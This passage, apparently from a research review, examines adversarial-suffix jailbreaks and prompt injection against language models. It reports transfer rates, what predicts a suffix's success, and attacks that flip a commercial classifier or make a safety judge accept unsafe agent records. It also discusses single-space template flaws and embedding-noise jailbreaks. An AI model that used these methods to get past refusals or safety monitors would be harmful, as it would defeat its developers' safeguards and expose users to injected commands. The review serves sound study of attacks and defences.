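Suffixes transferred worst to models trained with preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. They also failed to transfer to some models without this training, such as OpenChat 3.5 7B. Even searching for suffixes directly on the preference-optimised models often failed. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes found this way raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues limited each search to 24 hours and don't claim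 that no effective suffixes exist.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B. Different requests, judges and compute budgets account for some of the gap, and the system prompt may also matter. Arditi and colleagues cite results from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests that keeps each model's default system prompt. In those results, a general form of GCG succeeded on 20.0% of requests for Llama 2 7B and 73.3% for Qwen 7B. A success rate for GCG on Llama 2 therefore means little without the test conditions.

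How reliably a model refuses ordinary harmful requests is a poor guide to how well it resists adversarial suffixes. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B on answers from the aligned version. The fine-tuned model refused almost as reliably as the aligned one, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five tests. Yet the search soon found suffixes that made it comply, which was much harder to do with the aligned version.

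Eddoubi and colleagues more recently compared five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They searched for strings that worked as suffixes, then tried each string both before and after the request. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which a string succeeded in either position.

| Found on | Tested on DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
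| DeepSeek | 12 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 52 |
| Mistral | 13 | 1 | 94 | 0 | 63 |
| Llama 2 | 25 | 5 | 59 | 41 | 73 |
| Vicuna | 12 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 97 |

Whether a suffix works depends more on the model being attacked than on the model it was found on. Every set of suffixes worked on more than half of the requests for Vicuna, while none from another model worked on Llama 2. A model that resists suffixes found on other models can still be vulnerable to a direct search, which succeeded on 46% of requests for Qwen2.5 even though suffixes from other models almost never worked on it. The figures for Vicuna also include any requests it would have answered without a suffix. Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 8% of AdvBench requests with no attack.

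### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work on a request other than the one used to find it. Let v be the refusal direction, h the hidden state after the request alone and h′ the state after the request with the suffix. They measured three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is h·v, the strength with which the request alone points along the refusal direction.
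- Suffix push is h·v − h′·v, the amount by which the suffix reduces this.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of h′ − h at right angles to v.

For example, if v is (1, 0), h is (5, 1) and h′ is (1, 4), the connectivity is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

They fitted a logistic regression for each model, using 990,000 suffix-request pairs. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when one property increases by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

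| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor of attack success on every model except Vicuna. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests that point more strongly along the refusal direction are harder to break, especially on Vicuna, though the effect on Llama 3.2 is not statistically significant. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

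How well a suffix works on a new request depends little on whether that request resembles the one used to find it. Similarity in meaning explains at most 4.8% of the variation, so a suffix found with a request about fraud is not much more likely to work on other requests about fraud than on requests about something else. This fits the attention account, in which the suffix weakens the influence of whatever request comes before it.

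Measuring suffix push requires running the model on the exact combination of request and suffix, so it isn't a forecast in the everyday sense. Unsurprisingly, a suffix that removes more of the refusal direction produces fewer refusals. The useful finding is how much suffix push matters compared with the other properties.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5 more often than suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. A larger push on Qwen2.5 was again associated with success. Transfer from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 had too few successes for the regression to show any significant effect.

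### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence about the mechanism comes from small models. The experiments on attention takeover used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the suffixes in the study of transfer predictors came from models with 1 to 13 billion. Only the work on the refusal direction included models with up to 72 billion, and it studied just one suffix, for the smallest model in the set.

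In July 2026, Cakar and colleagues reported that small models remained vulnerable to suffixes while larger ones resisted them. Their searches for suffixes used limited compute, so the larger models may be safer or may only take more compute to attack.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) applied GCG to prompt injection. The attack aimed to make an agent issue a tool call that the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. The attacker's text appeared inside a tool result and consisted of a plain command with optimised tokens before and after it. The researchers tested 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from the AgentDojo benchmark, and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's action.

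The attack succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model used for the search. Across the attack methods in the study, text optimised over many tasks did at least as well as text optimised for a single task, and it also worked on new tasks. Universal attack text can therefore do more than overcome refusals.

The strings found on small open models did not work on GPT-5, a commercial model from 2025. GPT-5 differs from Qwen3-4B in size, training and developer, so the comparison can't show which difference made the strings fail.

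Failed transfer from small open models also doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to a search aimed at it. Hofer and colleagues tried a method that needs no gradients, in which another language model writes readable injections and revises them based on the target's responses. It succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5. With four attempts per case, its success rate on GPT-5 rose to about 30%, so some untrusted text does flip GPT-5's decisions.

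## What a successful suffix attack proves

Hofer and colleagues put their attack text in a tool result. In most other experiments on suffixes, the harmful request and the suffix are both in the user's message. When a suffix in the user's message gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, the result may not be evidence about instruction-data separation at all.

### When the user writes both parts

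Willison's test distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. Zverev and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as a different problem, because separation concerns where an instruction comes from rather than whether it is harmful. When a user types a harmful request followed by a suffix, both come from the user. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction from someone entitled to give instructions, so its refusal training has failed but it has not mistaken one person's words for another's.

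This objection applies to many of the experiments. It is weaker when a developer's prompt forbids harmful answers, because the suffix then helps the user override a more authoritative instruction. Pant and colleagues count everything the user writes as untrusted, so they can treat a suffix jailbreak as a violation of Semantic-Faithful Control if the suffix leaves the meaning of the request unchanged.

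### Whether a suffix has meaning

Pant and colleagues think suffixes easily meet this condition. They write that a suffix found by search adds no relevant content "under any reasonable" definition of equivalence. But a string that looks like noise to people can still have content that a model uses. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) rewrote the background text of question-answering tasks as unreadable strings. Models given these strings kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one dataset and 61.6% on another.

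A suffix can also have the same effect as an ordinary instruction. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) computed a vector that makes a model answer in German when added to its hidden states, then searched for text suffixes that produce the same hidden states. The suffixes reproduced the German effect almost perfectly. Suffixes that imitated a vector that suppresses refusal worked less well. The models avoided stock refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier counted only some of their answers as harmful.

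A suffix can both carry meaning and jailbreak a model. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, all rewritten either as verse or as numbered points, and searched for a suffix that produces each format. They then added the suffixes to 500 other harmless prompts and to 520 harmful requests.

| Suffix | Model | Harmless prompts answered in the format | Harmful requests answered |
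|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Llama 2 7B | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Numbered points | Llama 2 7B | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Verse | Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points | Mistral 7B | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Conversely, some suffixes that the researchers had searched for using harmful answers imposed a style instead. One made a model give health tips as a program in BASIC, an old programming language.

If a suffix means "answer in numbered points", the request with the suffix is not equivalent to the request alone. Semantic-Faithful Control allows the model to treat the two differently, so a change in its response is not a violation.

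This defence justifies the definition but not the model's behaviour, because whether a model helps with a harmful request should not depend on whether the user wants numbered points. A sensible equivalence relation for refusals would therefore ignore the format. The Llama 2 results also suggest that the format was not what mattered, since both suffixes produced their formats about equally often but only one undid refusals.

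Zhao, Li and colleagues also compared hidden states, using versions of the suffixes made of freely chosen embeddings instead of tokens. With the verse suffix, Llama 2's last hidden state had a correlation of 0.95 with the state for the request alone and 0.54 with the state for the suffix alone. With the numbered-points suffix, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.78. The numbered-points suffix dominated the hidden state and was also the one that undid refusals, which fits the attention results of Ben-Tov and colleagues. A useful further test would be to ask for numbered points in plain English. If the model still refused, the format could not explain why the suffix undid refusals.

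The meaning objection also becomes circular if the only evidence of meaning is the model's behaviour. Every string that flips a decision would then count as meaningful, and no model could violate Semantic-Faithful Control. The definition therefore needs a standard of meaning that does not depend on the model under test.

### Suffixes in a stranger's document

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) largely avoids both objections. It describes an attack on Jev, a commercial language model from TypeSafe that makes decisions and never writes text. The developer sends Jev a question, such as whether a news story is about sport, and a document in a separate field. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. An outsider can change only the document.

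For each of nine datasets, Liu and colleagues used ten documents to find one suffix, then appended it to 24 or 30 new documents. They chose documents for which Jev had correctly answered "yes" with a probability of at least 80%. They excluded words related to the question's subject from the suffixes, so the suffixes could not change the correct answer. For example, a report on a football match is still about sport with a few odd words at the end.

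The suffixes changed Jev's answer from "yes" to "no" for 114 of the 264 new documents (43%), with rates ranging from 10% to 67% across the datasets. None of its answers changed when the researchers added a neutral note or nothing.

The suffixes did not work as commands. Ordinary injections that ordered Jev to give the wrong answer failed in all 10,240 paired tests on emails, even when they included a forged copy of Jev's output. They also failed in 1,620 tests on other datasets.

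Liu and colleagues then changed the successful suffixes to see what made them work. In a new run, the original suffixes flipped 122 of the 264 documents. When the researchers replaced the word for the negative answer with its opposite, the suffixes flipped only 3% of the documents tested. Shuffling the words stopped every flip. A command would usually still work after some rewording.

The suffixes' effect also depended on the form of the question. On five datasets, Jev answered the same question in yes/no and multiple-choice form. The suffixes that flipped many yes/no answers left the multiple-choice answer correct for all 150 documents. If Jev had been obeying a command in the document, both answers should have changed.

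The researchers also added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. The total number of flips rose from 122 to 155. The warning reduced flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets, but on the other five, the suffixes now flipped 29 or 30 of every 30 documents. The warning, though trusted text, happened to share words with those suffixes, and further tests suggested that the shared words completed a pattern the suffix had started.

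In these results, untrusted text reversed decisions without changing the facts in question, which violates even the weaker form of Semantic-Faithful Control. This does not show that Jev confuses data with instructions. Jev followed none of the plain commands in the tests, so it could score very well on separation and still be easy to manipulate. A developer who wants to keep strangers from controlling a decision needs protection both against commands hidden in data and against text that sways the decision without giving a command.

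Most of the questions were about topics, such as whether a story is about sport, and the answer is a control decision only if some software acts on it. Liu and colleagues also tested Jev as a safety judge that reads records of what an AI agent has done. A suffix in one tool output made Jev accept 9 of 30 unsafe records on one benchmark, and another suffix made it accept 1 of 30 on a second benchmark. The more successful suffix was a false note that a reviewer had found the record safe. Judging safety is closer to a real security decision, but the note clearly has a meaning, so the meaning objection applies again.

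TypeSafe does not publish Jev's weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two fields stay separate inside the model, or how far the results apply to chat models.

### Three assumptions about models in general

Pant and colleagues want to draw a broader conclusion from successful suffixes. They make three "genericity" assumptions, which are meant to exclude only unusual models:

- The path assumption is that changes in untrusted text can reach the control-relevant hidden states. The linear maps from the untrusted positions to those states are not all zero, and they do not cancel every change an adversary could make.
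- The readout assumption is that small changes to those hidden states alter the control probabilities. This holds for the directions in which untrusted text can move the states, almost everywhere in the region of interest.
- The overlap assumption is that the control-relevant hidden states for trusted and untrusted text do not form two completely separate sets.

Pant and colleagues write that the success of universal suffixes and of many-shot jailbreaks, which use long runs of examples, validates the path and readout assumptions. They say only that the success of suffixes is consistent with the overlap assumption.

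One successful suffix is enough to support the path assumption for the model under attack. Text can affect a decision only through the hidden states, so if changing the text reversed the decision, the change must have acted through those states.

One successful attack shows that the model is sensitive to the suffix somewhere, but the readout assumption requires sensitivity almost everywhere. Let p(x) be the probability of refusing when the suffix has embeddings x. Suppose p is 0.95 for a harmless string and 0.38 for an adversarial suffix of the same length. The slope of p must be nonzero somewhere on the straight line between the two points. But p could stay at exactly 0.95 almost everywhere and fall only near the adversarial suffix.

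Pant and colleagues argue that a model that violated these assumptions would not respond to user input at all. That would be true if no change could ever affect the decision, but the readout assumption can fail in one region while the model responds normally in another.

A successful suffix attack is not evidence for the overlap assumption either. A model could attach a number to every hidden state, +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text, so that the two sets never overlap. If the rest of the model ignored this number, a command in untrusted text could still control it. The same-source objection also applies. When the request and the suffix both come from the user, the experiment does not compare trusted text with untrusted text, so it can't show whether their hidden states overlap.

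### From one flip to almost everywhere

Mathematics can fill many of the gaps in the evidence for the readout assumption. A suffix of n tokens, each embedded as d numbers, is a point x in nd-dimensional space. The model's weights and the rest of the prompt stay fixed.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last hidden state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings as well as the weights. The probability of refusing is then real-analytic too, because the remaining steps are. Let x<sub>0</sub> be a harmless string of the same length as the suffix, and define

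$$A(x)=p(x)-p(x_0).$$

If an adversarial suffix x<sub>1</sub> changes the probability of refusing, then A(x<sub>1</sub>) is not zero. As in the injectivity proof, A can then be zero only on a set with no volume. Mityagin (2015) gives a short proof of this rule in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*.

Near a zero where the function has a nonzero slope, the zeros form a surface with one dimension fewer than the surrounding space, so they have no volume. Where the slope is also zero, Mityagin takes further derivatives until one of them has a nonzero slope. One eventually must, because a real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at a zero would be zero everywhere. All the zeros therefore lie on a countable collection of surfaces, which together have no volume.

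Almost every point x therefore gives a different probability of refusing than x<sub>0</sub> does. The same argument applied to the derivatives of p shows that the slope of p is nonzero almost everywhere. This result is close to the readout assumption, but it describes the whole path from the embeddings rather than the last part. It has the same exceptions as the injectivity theorem, including rounding and the jumps in mixture-of-experts models.

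### How small the changes can be

A nonzero change can still be far too small to matter. Here is an invented example in which x is a single number:

$$p(x)=0.95-0.9\,e^{-100(x-3)^2}.$$

At x = 3 the probability of refusing is only 0.05, so the attack succeeds. The probability is below one half only when x is between about 2.92 and 3.08, which is less than 2% of the range from 0 to 10. At x = 4 the probability differs from 0.95 by about 3 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, which a computer would lose in rounding. The slope is still nonzero everywhere except at x = 3, so the model is sensitive almost everywhere in the mathematical sense, even though very few values of x flip its decision.

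Real inputs have a further restriction, because an attacker has to use tokens. Suppose the only tokens are at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and take a different function:

$$p(x)=0.95-0.9\sin^2(\pi x).$$

The probability of refusing is below one half at half of all points, but exactly 0.95 at every token. An attacker would succeed easily if free to choose any number, but would always fail if limited to tokens. Mityagin's theorem allows this, because a finite set of points has no volume. The earlier argument about weights rules out such exact equality in almost all models, but it does not imply that any token flips the decision.

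In experiments, free embeddings are also more powerful than tokens. When Zhao, Li and colleagues searched for suffixes using harmful answers, the best token suffix worked on 77.8% of requests for Llama 2 7B, while the best free-embedding suffix worked on all of them. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 92.3% and 100%. Part of the difference may come from the search, since tokens are harder to optimise.

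*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a much stronger result about free embeddings. For almost all weights, a standard transformer can produce essentially any sequence of final hidden states from some sequence of input embeddings.

Their proof uses the structure of a layer, which adds its input x to a function f of a normalised copy of x. To produce a chosen output y, one needs an input that satisfies

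$$x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN is the normalisation. Normalisation keeps its output within a fixed distance of zero, so f(LN(x)) can never be longer than some number M. The right-hand side therefore sends every point in a large enough ball to another point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point is the required input. The same argument works for a sequence of vectors, and for one layer after another.

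As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. But they say their theorems do not directly apply to prompt attacks, because a prompt can supply only the embeddings of real tokens. The proof also gives no efficient way to find such inputs and does not show how common they are.

### The bridge proposition

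Pant and colleagues claim that almost every change to a control-relevant state also changes the control probabilities. They call this claim the bridge proposition, and the path and readout assumptions support it. Let z be the state, g(z) the control probabilities the model computes from it, and δ the change in z when an equivalent text replaces the original.

The proof approximates g using its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The directions in which this approximation does not change form a space with fewer dimensions than the space of all directions, so they have zero volume within it.

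This step is valid only for infinitely small changes, and replacing one text with another makes a finite change. For example, the function z² has a nonzero slope at −1, but moving from −1 to 1 doesn't change its value. Real-analyticity can repair the proof. The difference g(z + δ) − g(z) is a real-analytic function of δ, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

Even with this repair, the proposition adds little to the readout assumption, under which the probabilities already respond almost everywhere. The proposition still does not cover actual texts, which produce only isolated points in the space of hidden states.

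The proposition also does not imply that a typical change is large enough to flip a decision. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the decision is whether to refuse. For small changes, only movement along one direction affects the refusal margin. A random change almost always has some component along that direction, but it is typically only about 1/64 of the change's length, since 64 is the square root of 4,096.

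Suppose the initial margin is 3.0, which gives a refusal probability of 0.953, and the most effective change of a certain length lowers the margin by 6.4, which reduces that probability to 0.03. If the margin varies linearly with the change, a typical random change of the same length moves the margin by only about 0.1 in either direction, leaving the probability between about 0.948 and 0.957. Both changes satisfy the conclusion of the bridge proposition, but only the most effective one flips the decision. Real text doesn't produce changes in random directions, so this example can't be used to estimate how often flips occur.

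### Weights, inputs and models

"Generic" can describe a model's weights, its inputs or a collection of models, and a successful suffix implies something different in each case.

A working suffix shows that two texts give different control probabilities at one setting of an architecture's weights. By the earlier argument, the same two texts then give different probabilities at almost all settings of those weights.

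This does not mean that the same suffix would flip the decision for almost all weights. If a suffix clearly flips the decision in one model, then by continuity it still does so after small enough changes to the weights, but those changes may have to be tiny. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes with high success rates on three base models never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. *Snare* is a defence against suffix searches, so these changes were probably not arbitrary, but the result still shows that an effective suffix can depend closely on a particular set of weights.

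For inputs, the conclusion depends on whether the cases are embeddings or token strings. Real-analyticity applies to embeddings, but the number of strings up to a given length is finite, so saying that "almost all" strings flip a decision requires specifying a share of those strings or a probability based on what people actually write. The FlipJev results show that a suffix can work across many documents and still be very unusual among strings, since each suffix worked on many documents but shuffled versions of the same suffixes worked on none.

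Companies have released a finite number of models, so a claim about them needs tests. Pant and colleagues describe suffixes as successful on "all major aligned models", but Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred inconsistently. Failed transfer is evidence against the claim that one suffix works on every model, but not against the claim that every model has some suffix that works on it.

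| What varies | What one successful suffix implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one architecture | For almost all weights, the same two texts give different control probabilities | Whether the suffix flips the decision in other versions of the model |
| Embeddings given to one model | Almost all embeddings of the same length change the control probabilities | How large the changes are and how many of them flip the decision |
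| Token strings given to one model | At least one string flips the decision | What share of strings, or of texts people write, does so |
| Released models | At least one model is vulnerable | Which other models are vulnerable, and to which strings |

The implications for weights and embeddings assume exact arithmetic and a real-analytic model.

### When one counterexample is enough

Pant and colleagues can refute a guarantee without most of these generalisations. One suffix that flips a decision without changing the relevant meaning refutes Semantic-Faithful Control for that model, however rare such suffixes are. The FlipJev suffixes are good counterexamples for Jev, but they do not prove that every possible model of the same kind must fail.

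The rarity of failures is also poor protection against an attacker who can search for them. In one FlipJev experiment, the attack searched for a separate suffix for each document. A search of 2,000 queries on an email took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. Across the nine datasets, such searches succeeded for 58 of 180 documents. Suffixes that already worked on several documents could flip new ones without further queries.

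For a developer facing this kind of attacker, whether a practical search can find a string that flips a decision matters more than what share of all strings would flip it. Such a string can exist and still be impractical to find. Most of the single-document searches failed within their budget, although the success rate was still rising when they stopped. The attacker's choice of string also has no bearing on documents by honest authors, who aren't searching for one.

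Pant and colleagues also reply that their main impossibility theorem does not depend on the genericity assumptions. This is true of the path and readout assumptions, which they use only for the bridge proposition, but only partly true of the overlap assumption. The main theorem relies on their earlier result that no method can perfectly recover the source of a text from its representation. For raw embeddings, that result requires only that trusted and untrusted texts share words. For hidden states, which the model uses to make its decision, the proof explicitly uses the overlap assumption.

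## How common the harmful inputs are

Nobody can say how often untrusted text flips a decision without first saying where the text comes from. For the assistant that summarises web pages, let B be the decision to email the user's files to a stranger. An input distribution 𝒟 gives each possible page u a probability. With s for the trusted instructions and δ for the control decision, as before, the quantity to measure is

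$$p_{\mathcal D}=\Pr_{u\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\delta(s\|u)=B\bigr].$$

The same model can have very different values of p for different distributions. Suppose that B occurs after 2% of the pages that a skilled attacker writes to cause it, that one web page in 100,000 is of this kind, and that no other page leads to B. For web pages in general, p is then two in ten million. If the assistant's users load ten million pages a day, the assistant still sends out someone's files about twice a day.

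### Probabilities too small to sample

If a tester measures p by running the model on n sampled pages and counting the failures, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is two in ten million, a test on a million pages would find no failures 82% of the time, and the tester would need about 15 million pages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding no failures on n pages supports only the claim that p is probably below 3/n, so finding none on 1,000 pages is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

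Sampling also can't distinguish between tiny probabilities such as 10<sup>−10</sup> and 10<sup>−20</sup>, because an event with either probability will almost never appear in the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) call the task of estimating such probabilities more accurately "low probability estimation", and compare two approaches to it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

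The first is importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a different distribution q that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the change:

$$p_{\mathcal D}=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim q}\left[\frac{\mathcal D(u)}{q(u)}\,\mathbf 1[\delta(s\|u)=B]\right].$$

The indicator **1** is 1 when the model makes decision B and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are a million equally likely strings and two of them lead to B. A search narrows the million to 100 strings that include both. Drawing from those 100 gives B 2% of the time, and each success is weighted by 10<sup>−6</sup>/10<sup>−2</sup>, or 10<sup>−4</sup>. The estimate is 0.02 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or two in a million, which is correct. If the search had missed one of the two strings, the estimate would have settled at one in a million, and the error would not have been visible in the data.

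One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods adapts GCG, a search that finds adversarial suffixes. Any attack search can be used this way if the tester can calculate how likely the search was to propose each input. Without those probabilities, a list of working suffixes gives only a lower bound on p, which is often too low to be useful. If 𝒟 picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each suffix has a probability of about 10<sup>−94</sup>, so a billion known suffixes would give a lower bound of about 10<sup>−85</sup>. The true share of 20-token strings that flip the decision could be far larger.

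The second approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a rare output without any input that causes it. In the better of Wu and Hilton's two versions, the tester records the model's last hidden state for n ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial states, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, so the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data.

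Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice for the next token. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, and established the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that recombines hidden states. A simpler extrapolation that fits a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

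Importance sampling has to find examples, so it fails when the search finds none. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. Treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of the probability. An aligned model might have flipping inputs that are similarly hard to find, and a failed attack search would then be weak evidence of how many there are.

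These methods are still far from measuring p for an email assistant. In the tests, the input tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in a real web page. The event was also a single output token, whereas a harmful tool call takes many. Evidence about real aligned models comes from cruder experiments, each with its own input distribution.

### Random changes to working suffixes

One such distribution comes from taking a suffix that works and randomly changing some of its characters. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) did this with GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered characters or replacing a continuous stretch. Changing between 5% and 20% of the characters at least halved the attack success rate in nearly every test, and for some kinds of change, 10% was enough to bring the rate below 1%.

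Most strings close to a working suffix therefore don't work. This fits the FlipJev result, in which shuffling the words of a suffix stopped every flip. This evidence covers only strings close to those a search had selected, so it can't be used to estimate how many working strings exist elsewhere.

Robey and colleagues turned this fragility into a defence. Their software makes N copies of the whole prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Let α be the probability that the model's answer to a changed copy is harmless. If the copies are independent and a tie counts as harmless, the defence returns a harmless answer with probability

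$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting exaggerates whatever the model does with most copies. With ten copies, the vote is harmful about 5% of the time if each copy has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, and 85% of the time if that chance is 70%.

The second case matters for jailbreaks that survive typing errors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested the defence on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. Many of the prompts were role-playing scenarios, which remain readable after one character in ten is changed. On Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, attack success rose from 24% without the defence to 38% with it. On Granite 4.1 30B it fell from 56% to 49%, and on DeepSeek-R1 32B it rose from 0% to 4%. The other three models gave no harmful answers with or without the defence.

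Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise weakened Phi-4's refusals by making the text unlike what the model had learned to refuse. The experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from that of voting, because the undefended model answered each prompt once, while the defended one answered ten changed copies. Running ten unchanged copies with the same vote would isolate the noise's effect.

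The increase may also be partly chance. Pratap and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.03, but they compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons, and one or two results that extreme would be expected by chance. Their test also treats the two sets of 100 prompts as unrelated, although they are the same prompts. The audit does establish that fragility is a property of suffixes found by search and not of jailbreaks in general, since many fluent attacks on these two models still worked after random changes.

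### A single space

Some inputs that make a model answer harmful requests can be found without a search. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that adding one space to the end of the chat template made Vicuna 7B answer harmful requests. They then tried the same change on other models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for six of the 14 models.

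| Model | Nothing added | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama 7B | 1 | 92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22 | 79 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. When they read 80 answers themselves, they agreed with this method on 74.

The proposed explanation starts with how text is split into tokens. Most spaces in English text become part of the following word's token, so a space with its own token is fairly rare and usually comes before a number. After a lone space, several models started their answers with a number, as if beginning a list, and continued from there instead of refusing. The space hardly changed Llama 2's and Llama 3's predictions for the first token, and both models kept refusing.

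The inputs here are harmful requests, each with a space added after the user's message, at the last position before the answer. On some models, the space turns nearly all refusals into compliance, so those refusals depended on a formatting detail unrelated to harm. But the developer's software writes the text at that position, so a stranger who ends a web page or an email with a space doesn't get the same effect. The finding is a warning to developers about faulty templates and only indirect evidence about untrusted input.

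Changes at this position could affect commercial models from the same period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answers with or without a space there, but a different single character raised its rate of harmful answers to 28%.

### Random noise in the embeddings

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the embedding of every token in the prompt without changing the text. They repeated this with fresh noise until the model gave a harmful answer. They tested six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

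Every model eventually gave a harmful answer to every request. Five of the models did so within 16 runs. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers to 93 of the requests within 20 runs, and the remaining requests took up to 160.

The perfect score means little for Mistral 7B and SmolLM3 3B, because even without noise they gave at least one harmful answer in 20 runs to 99 and 97 of the 100 requests, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B's score is more informative, because without noise it gave harmful answers to only 8 requests. With noise, the first harmful answer came after 1.8 runs on average, which suggests that about half or more of the noisy runs produced one.

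This need not conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a random change to a hidden state barely moved the refusal margin, because that calculation was for small changes and the noise here was large. On three of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the noise was about twice as long as the prompt's own embeddings. Dubey and colleagues also tuned the noise strength for each model, trying several values on a small set of harmful requests and keeping the one that worked best. With stronger noise, the rate of harmful answers fell again and more of the output became nonsense.

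Flips are common under this distribution. In these models, large regions of embedding space around a harmful request lead to harmful answers. But Dubey and colleagues note that useful prompts may fill only a tiny part of that space. Adding the noise also requires write access to the model's embedding layer, which someone writing a web page does not have.

### Suffixes after ten steps of search

If working suffixes were extremely rare among token strings, a search should need many steps to reach one. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) stopped GCG early on Mistral 7B to see how much searching it takes. They found suffixes for ten harmful requests and tried them on eight others. The suffixes worked on the new requests 30.0% of the time after 10 search steps and 36.2% of the time after 500.

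In a related test with 15 finished suffixes from five models, those that scored worst on the search's own measure worked on new requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that scored best. Wertheizer and colleagues suspect that a long search fits the suffix too closely to the request it started from.

Mistral 7B is a poor model for testing whether working suffixes are common, so the 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. In the experiments on embedding noise, the model eventually answered almost every harmful request unaided, and Lin and colleagues counted harmful answers to 21% of requests with nothing added. The versions, requests and judges differ between these studies, so we can't simply subtract one figure from another. The early-stopping comparison also begins at ten steps, and without results for a random suffix we can't tell how much those steps contributed.

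Tests on other models gave the opposite result. Suffixes transferred to new requests less than 1% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that suffixes which work on many requests are a product of weak safety training, not a basic property of transformers. A short search is enough to find strings that often accompany a harmful answer from Mistral 7B, but it would be wrong to assume the same of the other three models.

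### Whether some short prompt exists

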